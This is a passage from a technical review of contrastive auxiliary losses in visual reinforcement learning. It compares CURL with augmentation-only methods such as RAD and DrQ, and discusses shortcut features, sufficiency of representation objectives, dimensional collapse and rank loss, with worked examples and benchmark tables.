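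In the maze, this loss would favour four clusters, one for each action, like the optimal actor encoder of Garcin and colleagues. It would also share that encoder's weakness once the goal moves.

The clusters seem to help with the original task. The loss improved Atari scores by an average of 3% on Space Invaders, 27% on Montezuma's Revenge and 33% on Ms. Pac-Man, although the standard deviations were 5, 15 and 31 points. In a boss fight from the 3D shooter Returnal, agents with the loss completed the first phase in 37.5% of trials, against 7.5% without it. That gap is large, but the percentages would fit 15 and 3 successes in 40 trials, which is a small sample.

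These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because an untrained agent acts almost at random. Pairs based on its early actions would be mostly noise, whereas a demonstrator's actions are informative from the start. Policy similarity embeddings pair situations that require similar behaviour, both immediately and later. Some robot systems pair images by the state of the robot's body.

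### When the score is the value function

With one particular choice of pairs, the contrastive loss can replace the critic's usual loss altogether. Let the anchor be an observation $s$ together with an action $a$, and let the positive be a state $g$ that the agent reaches later in the same episode. Draw the gap so that a state $t$ steps ahead has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, and draw the negatives from the states that agents reach in general. The ideal score is then

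$$s^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log p(g)$$

The term $p(g \mid s,a)$ is a discounted probability of being at $g$ in the future. If the agent gets a reward of $1-\gamma$ for every step it spends at $g$, and no other reward, the expected return of action $a$ equals $p(g \mid s,a)$. The second term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest expected return.

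Suppose the goal makes up 0.5% of all later states. Its discounted probability is 2% after moving left and 1% after moving right. The ideal scores are $\log 4 = 1.39$ and $\log 2 = 0.69$, so the agent should move left.

Eysenbach and colleagues built an agent on this idea in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Goal-conditioned means that the agent receives the goal as an extra input. The contrastive loss is not auxiliary in this agent, because it is the only loss that trains the critic. A separate policy network learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highest. With no second critic loss, there is no need for the weight $\lambda$, and testing the agent without the contrastive loss would make no sense because it would leave the critic untrained.

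### Which pairs keep enough for optimal control?

An auxiliary loss gives no such guarantee, and its features may omit something the agent needs. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, worked out when this can happen. They call a representation sufficient if any two states with the same vector also have the same optimal expected return for every action. An objective is sufficient if every representation that maximises it is sufficient. They compare three objectives, where $Z_t$ is the vector at time $t$ and $A_t$ the action:

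- forward information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$: the current vector and action should predict the next vector
- state-only information, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$: the current vector should predict a later one, without the action
- inverse information, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$: two vectors should reveal the action that was taken between them

Contrastive predictive coding and Augmented Temporal Contrast belong to the state-only group. Rakelly and colleagues prove that forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state, and that the other two objectives are not.

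Their counterexample for state-only information has four states, A, B, C and D, with a reward only in C. From A, one action leads to C and the other to B. From D, the effects of the two actions are swapped. From B and C, the two actions lead back to A and D. The data come from an agent that picks both actions equally often.

If each state has its own vector, the next vector is equally likely to be any of four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current vector narrows the possibilities to two, which leaves 1 bit. The state-only information is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

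If A and D instead share one vector, the next vector is A/D half of the time and B or C a quarter of the time each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. From A/D the next vector is B or C with equal probability, but from B or C it is always A/D, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits. The information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, the same as before, so both encoders score equally well on the objective. But the agent needs opposite actions in A and D to reach the reward, and it can no longer tell them apart. Planning with the merged states achieved a return of 0.5, against an optimum of 1.0.

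The difference appears when the action is included. With separate vectors, the current state and the action determine the next state, so the forward information is 2 bits. After the merger, knowing that the current state is A/D and which action was taken still leaves B and C equally likely as the next state, and the forward information drops to 1 bit.

This problem can arise with things the agent can change at will from one step to the next. It does not arise in the maze, because under random movement no two cells have the same probabilities for the next cell, so merging any two would lose state-only information.

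Rakelly and colleagues built a game in which the player moves a gripper sideways to catch falling fruit. The gripper has to be open to catch the fruit, but one action is enough to open or close it, so under a random policy its present state doesn't help predict its future state. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained a Soft Actor-Critic agent on top. From the state-only features, a decoder could tell whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance, and the agent could do no better than move under the fruit and open the gripper at random. Inverse information, which trains the encoder to work out the agent's actions, failed in a simpler version of the game without a gripper. The agent doesn't control the fruit, so the encoder could work out the actions without recording the fruit's position. Forward information matched or beat reinforcement learning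 directly from the images in every case. Its loss differed from the state-only loss only in that the action was appended to the anchor's vector.

Random coloured circles in the background made the gap larger. Forward information has a drawback here too, because it favours features for everything predictable, relevant or not. The encoder handled circles that bounced around the screen, but the researchers warn that a more complex moving background could use up its capacity. Forward information can also be insufficient when the reward depends directly on the action rather than on the state.

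These experiments are a harder test than the usual setting for an auxiliary loss. The encoder was frozen, so further training could not restore the missing information about the gripper. Usually the critic's gradient also trains the encoder and can add what the contrastive loss leaves out, if the agent gets enough reward to learn from. That may be why state-only losses often help in practice despite the negative result.

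### Shortcut features

The choice of negatives can cause a different failure. Suppose every episode in the maze has its own wall colour, and the anchor and positive come from the same episode while the negatives come from others. An encoder that records only the colour can identify the positive every time, so its loss can approach zero without encoding the agent's position. Because InfoNCE's gradients shrink with the error, the encoder then gets almost no training signal to learn position.

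The damage depends on how well the colour identifies the episode. With 512 candidates and eight colours, about 64 candidates share the anchor's colour. The encoder can use colour alone to lower the loss from $\log 512$, or 6.24, to about $\log 64$, or 4.16, but it has to learn something else to lower it further.

The choice of negatives had a mild effect on the features in early speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues. A linear probe identified 57.3% of speech sounds when all the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, 64.6% when they came from other recordings of the same speaker, and 65.2% when they came from the same recording. A speaker's voice stays constant through a recording, so when the negatives come from a mixture of speakers, the voice alone is often enough to pick out the positive.

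Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found a severe case in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls to targets. Each level had a different random wall pattern. Positives came from the same trajectory (the recorded sequence of states from one attempt) and negatives came from other trajectories, so the encoder learned to pick out the positive by recognising the walls. It reached nearly 100% accuracy almost at once, but the distances between its vectors had little to do with the number of moves between states. In a two-dimensional plot, each trajectory formed a small, isolated clump.

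Their analysis splits each state into a context $C$, which stays constant through a trajectory, and a part that changes. If $X$ is the anchor and $X_+$ the positive, and the anchor already shows the whole context, then

$$I(X_+; X \mid C) = I(X_+; X) - I(X_+; C)$$

Training with the usual loss raises a lower bound on the first term on the right, which includes everything the pair shares, even context. Suppose a pair in the maze shares 3 bits about wall colour (eight equally likely colours) and 4 bits about position. The usual objective can capture all 7 bits, and the 3 about colour are easy to learn. If the negatives come from episodes with the same wall colour, the loss targets the left-hand side instead, which is just the 4 bits about position. Colour is then equally common among positives and negatives, so it cancels in the ideal score.

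### Negatives from the same trajectory

A program usually can't tell in advance which parts of an image are context. Ziarko and colleagues avoid this problem with a few lines of code that draw more than one positive pair from each trajectory in the batch. Each pair supplies negatives for the others, so some negatives come from the anchor's own trajectory, typically from further away in time.

Two pairs per trajectory worked well in all the settings tested. Each anchor then has only one negative from its own trajectory in a batch of 512, but that negative has a large effect on the loss. An encoder that recognises only the walls can rule out the other 510 negatives but can't tell the remaining one from the positive. Its loss stays at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, until it learns something about time.

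The researchers tested the method on five puzzles and measured how well distances between vectors predict the order of states in a trajectory. It improved most on the ordinary contrastive loss in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, the two puzzles with a constant layout, as the diagnosis predicts. It also helped on Rubik's Cube, which has no fixed context. A few moves leave much of the cube unchanged, so the overlap between two states can serve as a slowly changing shortcut.

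| Puzzle, solved without search | Same-trajectory negatives | Ordinary contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube, mean moves | 448.7 | 1,830.3 |
| 15-puzzle, mean moves | 82.4 | 119.5 |

In these tests the program always moved to the neighbouring state whose vector was closest to the goal's. It solved every test cube within 6,000 moves, although a beginner's method needs only about 100. Without search, it mostly failed at Sokoban, probably because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. With a search algorithm limited to 6,000 states, the program solved 63% of cubes, compared with 54% for the ordinary loss. According to the paper's introduction, the method beats existing methods on four of the five puzzles, but according to its results section, the method is strictly best on only two.

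Raising the share of negatives from the same trajectory lowered performance considerably in many of the puzzles. Using only these negatives also made the results worse, unlike in the speech experiment. Adding one extra negative from the trajectory to each anchor's candidates worked poorly as well. Ziarko and colleagues think this is because the added negative has no positive of its own to hold it in place, so its vector can drift arbitrarily far away.

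The remedy also doesn't make the encoder discard information about the context. To judge which of two Sokoban states is closer to a third, the encoder still has to take account of the walls, since they determine which moves are possible, but recognising them no longer lowers the loss by itself. In the main speech experiment, where some negatives came from the same recording, a linear classifier could still identify which of 251 speakers was talking with 97.4% accuracy.

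The puzzle programs had no policy network. Ziarko and colleagues trained the encoders on recorded trajectories, then planned using the distances and each puzzle's known rules. They also trained encoders on recordings of a simulated robot hand, where the rank correlation between distance and time was above 0.9 with same-trajectory negatives and between 0.5 and 0.8 without them. The hand's starting position differs between recordings, and the researchers suspect that it acts as context that fades slowly. An auxiliary loss that uses the same kind of pairs should allow the same shortcut wherever levels or backgrounds change between episodes, but these experiments do not measure how much that would harm a reinforcement-learning agent's performance.

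## Does the benefit come from the contrastive loss or from image augmentation?

Srinivas and colleagues compared CURL, which adds both a contrastive loss and random crops to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), with a plain SAC agent that learned from uncropped images. CURL's threefold higher score could therefore come from the loss, the crops or both.

Cropping could well help even without the contrastive loss. The critic trains on the same stored images many times, so it can memorise the value of each one from incidental details. CURL's crops turn each stored image into more than 250 slightly different ones, all with the same action and reward. To give them all about the same value, the critic needs features that change little when the image shifts slightly. The contrastive loss is stricter because it requires two crops of the same image to have similar vectors, not just similar values.

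### RAD and DrQ

Two methods from 2020 use altered images without any auxiliary loss. All three of CURL's authors also worked on the first, RAD (Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data). As Li and colleagues describe it, RAD only crops or shifts each image at random before the learner receives it. DrQ (Data-regularized Q), by Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, makes two altered copies of each image and averages the critic's estimates for them. If the critic values an action at 0.80 in one copy and 0.84 in the other, DrQ uses 0.82, which removes some of the error caused by the image's position in the frame.

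### Nineteen losses on the same crops

Li and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss in CURL's code with each of 18 alternatives, most of them not contrastive. They also ran SAC with CURL's crops and no auxiliary loss. Each agent trained for 100,000 simulator steps on six DeepMind Control tasks, with ten random seeds per task. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, and each score below is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs.

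| Task | SAC, no crops | SAC, crops | CURL | RAD | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 71 | 541 | 730 | 880 | 915 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 225 | 563 | 472 | 786 | 692 |
| Cheetah run | 121 | 172 | 215 | 388 | 360 |
| Finger spin | 239 | 725 | 718 | 910 | 936 |
| Reacher, easy | 205 | 654 | 570 | 509 | 714 |
| Walker walk | 100 | 422 | 443 | 522 | 524 |
| Average | 160 | 513 | 524 | 666 | 690 |

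Crops alone raise the average by 353 points, and the contrastive loss adds 11 more. CURL is ahead of SAC with crops on three tasks and behind on three. The scores vary a lot between seeds, and a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations gives the 11-point difference a standard error of about 33. The loss might therefore raise the average by 75 points or lower it by 50, but either effect would be small compared with that of the crops.

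Li and colleagues ranked all the methods by standardising the scores within each task and adding them up, so that an average method gets 0. SAC with crops scored 0.99, and 11 of the 19 auxiliary losses scored lower. Only CURL and two variants of it use negatives, so this count is weak evidence against contrastive losses. Those three scored slightly higher than SAC with crops, at 1.13, 1.32 and 1.45. The best single loss was DINO, at 3.96, which matches the outputs for two crops of the same image and uses no negatives. SimSiam also compares crops without negatives, but it scored −12.5, worse than SAC without crops.

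No single loss matched RAD (5.31) or DrQ (6.03). That comparison doesn't isolate the losses, because both methods alter images differently by default. RAD mostly places the image at a random position in a larger frame, and DrQ shifts it. When Li and colleagues gave DrQ the same crops as CURL, its score fell to 3.90. This is still well above CURL's 1.13, so averaging two value estimates may be a better use of a second crop than a contrastive loss. The two agents also differ in a squashing function after the encoder, but removing it from the default DrQ made little difference to the total score.

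Small changes to the crops can matter more than the loss. With images of 88 by 88 pixels instead of 100 by 100, which leaves a much narrower margin for cropping, SAC's score rose from 172 to 355 on the cheetah task and fell from 422 to 192 on the walker task. Adding CURL's loss changed these two scores by only 43 and 21 points. Researchers who tune the augmentation for one agent and not the other could easily mistake the effect of the tuning for an effect of the loss.

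### Searching for a combination

The contrastive loss may help only when combined with the right other losses. Li and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary search that trained agents with many weightings of six losses and moved towards the weightings that scored best. The search also adjusted the crop sizes.

Two searches used only the cheetah task, and a third used all six tasks. The contrastive loss received a weight of 0 in the first search, about 0.0005 in the second and 0.005 in the third. In the second and third, most of the weight went to losses for predicting quantities such as the next vector, the reward or the action. The main one in the third search, with a weight of about 1.3, was for predicting the action and the reward from two successive observations. The losses have different scales, so their weights are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the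 contrastive loss contributed little.

The third search produced an agent that scored 5.50, slightly above RAD but still below DrQ. Li and colleagues evaluated it on the same six tasks they had used for the search, which gave it an advantage.

### Atari and a real robot

The pattern was different on seven Atari games, with 20 seeds and 100,000 decisions per run. In these experiments, only the auxiliary losses used cropped images, while Rainbow learned from the originals. Because this setup also builds on CURL's official code, CURL's published Atari scores may not have the confound that affects its robot-control scores. The setup also separates the effect of augmentation from the effect of the contrastive loss. Efficient Rainbow alone had a standardised score of 2.07. The score was −2.22 when Rainbow trained on altered images, and −0.52 when CURL's loss was added but Rainbow still learned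 from the original images.

Neither image augmentation nor the contrastive loss helped overall, although one game accounts for much of the drop. On Battle Zone, Efficient Rainbow scored 14,840, compared with 4,770 with augmented images and 5,100 with CURL. CURL was ahead on four of the other six games. Image reconstruction, at 4.82, was the only auxiliary loss that clearly beat Efficient Rainbow, even though it had fallen below the plain cropped baseline on DeepMind Control. A search for a weighting on Frostbite produced an agent that improved on Efficient Rainbow in only two of the seven games.

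Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move its suction cup close to a cube, using images from two cameras. Without image alterations, the agent failed to learn. The best agent used plain crops and no auxiliary loss. It beat CURL and the agent from the first search, and even DrQ. This is only one simple task, but it shows that crops can help outside simulators and that the best way to alter images on DeepMind Control isn't always the best elsewhere.

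### Imitation learning

In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2021), Chen, Toyer and colleagues asked a similar question about agents that copy an expert's actions. Imitation removes some of the noise of reinforcement learning because the training data stay fixed. They combined imitation with five auxiliary losses on ten tasks from three benchmarks, and ran control agents with and without image augmentation. Two of the losses were contrastive: SimCLR, which pairs two augmented copies of an image, and a version of contrastive predictive coding that pairs successive observations.

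Altering the images usually had a larger effect than adding the contrastive loss. On an easy reaching task, altered images raised the score of plain imitation from 452 to 874, and adding SimCLR's loss raised it to 889. In Fruitbot, a Procgen game, the score on new levels rose from 2.2 to 13.7 with altered images but fell to 8.5 when SimCLR was added. SimCLR as an auxiliary loss beat the augmented baseline on all three DeepMind Control tasks but did worse, often only slightly, on every measure from the other two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that they might have concluded that such losses typically help if they had tested only on DeepMind Control.

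Image augmentation can also lower scores. On the finger-spinning task, plain imitation scored 940 without augmentation and 730 with it. Chen and colleagues think this is because the objects never change location, so the agent learns nothing useful from shifted images, while rotating the image obscures the finger's angle, which determines the right action. All five auxiliary losses scored between 725 and 755 on this task. Four of them beat plain imitation with augmentation, and would have looked like modest successes if plain imitation had not also been tested without it.

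The study also suggests why contrastive features may be a poor fit for some tasks. In CoinRun, a platform game, the SimCLR encoder responded mainly to the background, which changes quickly as the player moves and so makes it easy to tell frames apart. Obstacles and coins matter more for the next action but are less useful for distinguishing frames. In the finger task, where the background hardly changes, the encoder responded mainly to the moving parts.

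These results can separate the effect of a loss from the effect of image augmentation only when the agent learns to predict actions. They may not apply to an encoder trained by a critic. Chen and colleagues speculate that predicting values may benefit more from features that capture coarse visual differences.

### Streaming reinforcement learning

In the streaming experiments by Nilaksh and colleagues, where the agent stores at most five observations, CURL failed but SPR raised the mean Atari score from 0.04 to 1.13. Both losses used the same encoder and image augmentations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss type.

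Image augmentation explains very little of SPR's gain. SPR still scored 1.06 without it when a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplied the prediction targets. The small memory doesn't explain the gain either, since storing five observations instead of one raised a different streaming agent's score only from 0.29 to 0.30. An auxiliary loss can therefore produce a large benefit without image augmentation.

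CURL's failure is harder to interpret because its agent had so few negatives. The experiment shows that CURL is unsuited to streaming, but not how much the contrastive loss contributes when there are hundreds of varied negatives.

### Three replies

These comparisons mostly involve short training runs in which both losses train the encoder at once, which could put contrastive losses at a disadvantage. But when Li and colleagues doubled the training to 200,000 steps, CURL did worse relative to SAC with crops. SAC with crops averaged 776 on the six tasks, while CURL averaged 690 and was behind on five of them. CURL's largest lead at 100,000 steps, on the ball-in-cup task, had disappeared (935 against 945). This is consistent with the contrastive loss only speeding up early learning, although the early lead may also have been chance.

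They also tried pretraining the encoder with CURL's loss alone on 100,000 steps of stored experience, then training the whole agent for another 100,000 steps using SAC with crops. The average score was 610, compared with 513 for the same amount of reinforcement learning with a new encoder. But the pretrained agent had used twice as much experience, and SAC with crops did much better when it learned from all 200,000 steps. Contrastive pretraining may still be worthwhile when stored experience is already available. Since 200,000 steps is a short run, these results also don't rule out a benefit over much longer training or on tasks where reward is very rare.

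The second reply is that return is a poor measure of features, which is correct because very different encoders can support equally good policies. Srinivas and colleagues found that the contrastive loss could train the convolutional layers almost on its own on most tasks, so it clearly teaches the encoder to extract useful information, even if an encoder trained with only crops and a critic can extract enough. But the objection also applies to claims in favour of the loss. Crops change the features too, and in the maze study by Wang and colleagues, random shifts alone matched the contrastive agent.

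On the cartpole task, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the simulator's true state from each agent's representation. Lower prediction error went with higher scores (correlation −0.63), but they took measurements throughout training, so part of this correlation may arise because both improve over time. On three other measures, including how similar the vectors of successive observations are, most agents ended up with about the same values, with or without an auxiliary loss. These results are weak evidence that the losses changed the features much, and they cover only one task.

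The third reply is that crops are the wrong source of pairs. Two crops of an image can teach the encoder little more than to ignore small shifts, which the critic can learn from cropped images anyway. Pairs based on time or behaviour contain information about what happens next, which crops can't supply. This seems the strongest of the three replies in principle, and some of the evidence supports it. On DeepMind Control, losses for predicting the reward scored well above the cropped baseline (3.83 for the best, against 0.99), and SPR's success in streaming also comes from predicting the future, but neither approach is contrastive. Liu and colleagues' return-based contrastive loss gave a small gain over the same network without it.

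But pairs based on time are not reliably better than crops. In the imitation study, the loss that paired successive observations helped on two DeepMind Control tasks but lowered scores on two tasks from MAGICAL, a benchmark in which the agent moves to marked regions and arranges objects. The MAGICAL scores fell from 0.43 to 0.01 and from 0.80 to 0.02. When the study used the same loss only to pretrain the encoder, the scores were 0.41 and 0.80, so the harm came from combining it with the imitation loss during training.

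### Controls for claims about features

To credit a change in the features to the contrastive term, a study needs several controls that CURL's original comparison lacked:

- An agent with the same image alterations and no contrastive loss. Ideally there are four agents: one with neither ingredient, one with each alone and one with both. In the loss-only agent, the contrastive loss receives crops while the reinforcement-learning loss receives the original images, as in the Atari tests.
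- Equal effort in tuning the alterations. A change in crop margin doubled one score and halved another, so a single fixed setting can favour either agent.
- The same number of encoder updates. In the SAC agents of Li and colleagues, the auxiliary loss adds an extra update for every batch. A control run could keep that update but assign the positives at random, which removes the information in the pairs.
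- Losses that use the same positives without negatives. If they change the features in the same way, the cause is the pulling together and not the contrast. One such loss is not enough, given how far apart DINO and SimSiam were.
- A common set of test observations. Agents that behave differently see different images, which can make their features look different. Li and colleagues avoided this by collecting 62,500 transitions with separate agents that learned directly from the simulator's state.
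- Comparisons at equal return as well as after equal training. In the study by Liu and colleagues, plain Rainbow eventually developed the same similarity pattern as the agent with the contrastive loss, so a difference halfway through training may only show that one agent learned faster.

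## Do the features become more compact?

Compactness is the easiest of the three claimed properties to quantify, but the word has at least four meanings. A compact representation can have few entries, use few of its available dimensions, have few entries active at any one time, or contain little irrelevant information. A contrastive loss affects these four properties differently.

In the maze, one encoder might output only the agent's row and column. Another might have an entry for every open cell and set only the entry for the agent's current cell to 1. Both record the agent's position. The first has two entries and uses two dimensions, but both entries are active nearly all the time. The second has more than a hundred entries and uses almost as many dimensions, but only one entry is active at a time. Adding an entry for the lamp that switches on and off at random would hardly change the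 size of either encoder, though it would add irrelevant information.

### Measures of compactness

The designer chooses the number of entries before training, so training can change only the other three properties. To find out how many dimensions the vectors use, researchers collect the vectors for many observations, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of the resulting table. Each singular value measures how far the vectors spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

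$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of $\log 4$, so the effective rank is 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.168, so the effective rank is about 1.2. The vectors still differ along four directions, but almost all of the variation lies along one.

Another common definition is the number of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 99% of the total. For the uneven shares above, this gives 3 instead of 1.2, so ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

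Effective rank measures how many directions the features spread across, which can be more than the number of quantities they encode. Suppose the agent walks around a ring-shaped corridor and the encoder places its positions evenly on a circle. One number is enough to specify where the agent is, but the effective rank is 2 because the circle spans two dimensions.

Sparsity is the share of entries that are zero, over $N$ observations and $d$ entries:

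$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}[z_{nj}=0]$$

If 8 of 32 entries are active for every observation, the sparsity is 0.75. Different observations may activate different entries, which is a good code. Or the same 24 entries may be zero for every observation, which makes them inactive units and wastes capacity. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers also have to count the zeros for each entry separately. In an encoder like CURL's, where a squashing function rarely outputs exactly zero, "zero" has to mean "below some threshold".

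Orthogonality measures how close the vectors of different observations are to being at right angles:

$$\text{orthogonality} = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m<n}\frac{|z_m^{\top}z_n|}{\|z_m\|\,\|z_n\|}$$

Orthogonality is 1 if every pair of vectors is perpendicular and 0 if all of them lie on one line through the origin. If two cells have perpendicular vectors, a linear head can correct its value estimate for one without changing its estimate for the other. But 32 dimensions allow at most 32 mutually perpendicular vectors, so high orthogonality requires many dimensions and is nearly the opposite of low rank.

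There is no comparable formula for irrelevant information, because what is irrelevant depends on the task. A practical test is to train linear probes to predict something known to be irrelevant, such as the lamp, and see whether they do worse on the features of an agent trained with the contrastive loss than on those of an agent trained without it.

### Pulling together and pushing apart

The contrastive loss has two opposing effects on the rank of the features. Pulling positive pairs together lowers it by removing variation, while pushing candidates apart raises it by spreading the vectors over more dimensions.

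Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, worked out the balance for a simple linear encoder. If $w$ is the encoder's weight on one direction of the input, then roughly

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \propto (V_{\text{between}} - V_{\text{within}})\,w$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is how much different observations vary along that direction, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much altered copies of the same observation vary along it. If $V_{\text{between}}$ is 4 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 1, the weight grows. If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 9 instead, the weight shrinks exponentially towards zero, and the representation loses that direction.

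CURL's crops could make the encoder drop some features. The loss trains the encoder to represent two crops of the same image similarly and crops of different images differently. Suppose a ball in a game moves only a few pixels up and down, while two crops of the same image can differ in position by as much as 15 pixels. The crops then change the ball's place in the frame more than the game does, so the encoder tends to drop that feature. The distance between the ball and the paddle is the same in both crops, so the encoder can keep it.

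The contrastive loss therefore removes the content that the alterations disturb most. If that content is irrelevant, the features become more compact in the fourth sense. The loss does not generally reward using fewer dimensions, and the push favours using all the directions that remain.

### Dimensional collapse and BarlowRL

Jing and colleagues developed this analysis to explain why networks trained on photographs with a contrastive loss, surprisingly, left some dimensions of their vectors almost unused despite the negatives. In this dimensional collapse, different images still get different vectors, unlike in complete collapse, but the vectors fill only part of the space.

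Negatives don't prevent the features from occupying a few dimensions, because the encoder only has to separate the positive from the other candidates. If the scores can be large enough, it can do this for 32 candidates by placing them around a circle, which takes two dimensions. CURL scores pairs with $q^{\top}Wk$, so if $W$ gives some directions of $q$ zero weight, the contrastive loss has no effect on $q$ along those directions.

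Jing and colleagues identify depth as the second cause. When a network multiplies the weights of several layers together, the gradient on each layer's weight for a given direction depends on how strong that direction already is in the other layers. Strong directions therefore grow faster than weak ones, which can still be close to zero when the loss stops falling. This can happen even if the alterations are mild.

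Cagatan and Akgun (2023), in *BarlowRL*, tried a remedy from image recognition. They kept CURL's crops and its slowly updated second encoder, but replaced InfoNCE with a loss called Barlow Twins:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda_{\text{BT}} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

$C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between entry $i$ of the vector for one crop and entry $j$ of the vector for the other crop. The loss uses no negatives. Its first sum is lowest when each entry has the same value for both crops, and its second is lowest when different entries are uncorrelated.

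Suppose all the entries of a 50-entry vector carried the same number. The first sum could still be zero, but the second would contain 2,450 correlations of 1. At the weight Cagatan and Akgun use, 0.0051, these would add about 12.5 to the loss. An encoder with 50 uncorrelated entries avoids that penalty. The loss therefore favors full rank, with every entry contributing something new, which is the opposite of compactness if compact means having few dimensions.

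The results on 26 Atari games after 100,000 decisions were good:

| Agent | Interquartile mean, % of human | Median, % of human |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| BarlowRL | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| DrQ | 22.3 | 21.1 |
| Efficient Rainbow | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| CURL | 11.3 | 9.2 |

Only BarlowRL's scores come from new runs. Cagatan and Akgun took the others from earlier papers, so differences in code and settings may explain part of the gap. CURL's score here comes from 100 later runs, and its median is about half the 17.5% that Srinivas and colleagues published. On these numbers, CURL does worse than the Rainbow agent it extends.

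Cagatan and Akgun say that BarlowRL outperforms CURL because it avoids dimensional collapse, but they report no effective rank or singular values for either method. They also attribute CURL's low score to having too few negatives in its batches. Training BarlowRL with $\lambda_{\text{BT}}$ set to zero and measuring the rank would help separate these two explanations, because setting $\lambda_{\text{BT}}$ to zero removes only the pressure against duplicate entries.

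### How reinforcement learning loses rank on its own

An agent's features can also lose rank without any contrastive loss. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn value estimates from stored experience, on Atari games and other tasks. These agents use bootstrapping, which means they train their estimate for one moment towards the reward plus their own estimate for the next moment. The effective rank of the features fell as the agents made more training updates, and performance often fell with it.

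The researchers did not see the same decline when they trained networks to predict the returns that had actually occurred, so they attribute it to bootstrapping. They argue that each round of training on the network's own outputs strengthens the directions that already dominate, while the weaker ones fade. They call the effect implicit under-parameterisation because the network can represent less, even though it has as many weights as before.

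*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in PPO agents on Atari games and simulated robots. PPO trains on each batch of experience several times, and more passes over the same batch made the decline worse.

The decline also undermines PPO's main safeguard, its limit on the size of each policy update. PPO switches off the gradient for an action once its probability has moved too far, and does so separately for each observation. If many observations have nearly the same feature vector, an update for one also changes the action probabilities for the others, including those whose gradients are already switched off. When the features collapsed, the policies deteriorated too. Penalising large changes in the features between updates reduced the problem.

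If an agent trained without the contrastive loss is losing dimensions it needs, the agent trained with it could perform better because its features have a higher rank. The contrastive loss gets its training signal from the observations rather than the agent's own value estimates, so it could plausibly slow the decline in rank. To test this, a study would have to track effective rank and inactive units in the same agent with and without the contrastive loss.

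### Keeping only the repulsion

Several recent papers on robot learning start from the view that features are already too compact. *D2PPO* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) works with diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. The policy network learns from demonstrations by predicting the noise added to an expert's action during training.

Zou and colleagues argue that this objective does nothing to keep features distinct. Two camera images that differ by a few millimetres can then get nearly the same vector even if the robot should move in opposite directions. Their remedy is to keep the repulsive half of InfoNCE and drop the positives:

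$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + \lambda L_{\text{disp}}, \qquad L_{\text{disp}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\, e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/\tau}$$

$L_{\text{diff}}$ is the noise-prediction loss, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two examples in the batch. Every example is a negative for every other. This dispersive loss has the same formula as Wang and Isola's uniformity measure, with $1/\tau$ in place of $t$, but its vectors have no fixed length. Zou and colleagues also tried a version based on the angle between vectors and one that penalises only pairs closer than a set margin.

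The vectors come from a hidden layer of the denoising network, not from the image encoder, although the gradient passes back into the encoder. Zou and colleagues tested the loss on an early, a middle and a late layer. The denoising network also receives the noisy action as input, so the loss can fall even if the vectors spread out according to the noise instead of the image.

In the first stage of training, which uses only demonstrations, the best version of the loss on each task gave these success rates:

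| Task | Without the loss | With the loss | Relative gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 87.0% | 90.0% | 3.4% | 23% |
| Move a can | 61.2% | 73.3% | 19.8% | 31% |
| Transport with two arms | 36.7% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 21% |

On a fourth task, fitting a square part, the relative gain was 31.3%. Zou and colleagues found that relative gain correlated closely with task length, and they conclude that harder tasks need more diverse features. Four tasks are very few to support this conclusion, and the same absolute improvement produces a larger relative gain when the starting point is low. The transport task, which is the hardest, benefited least of the three in the table when measured by the share of failures removed.

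The gains are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of five versions of the loss. The version based on angles, for example, lowered success on the lifting task by 5.7%. An early layer worked best for lifting and a late one for transport. For the square task, the late layer is listed as best in the paper's text but the early one is in its list of settings, which makes the pattern across tasks less certain.

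On the square task, a dispersive loss with a weight of 0.5 improved success by 14.3%, but a weight of 0.3 made it worse than using no dispersive loss. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop to insufficient regularisation. But a loss that is too weak should have little effect, so random variation between runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

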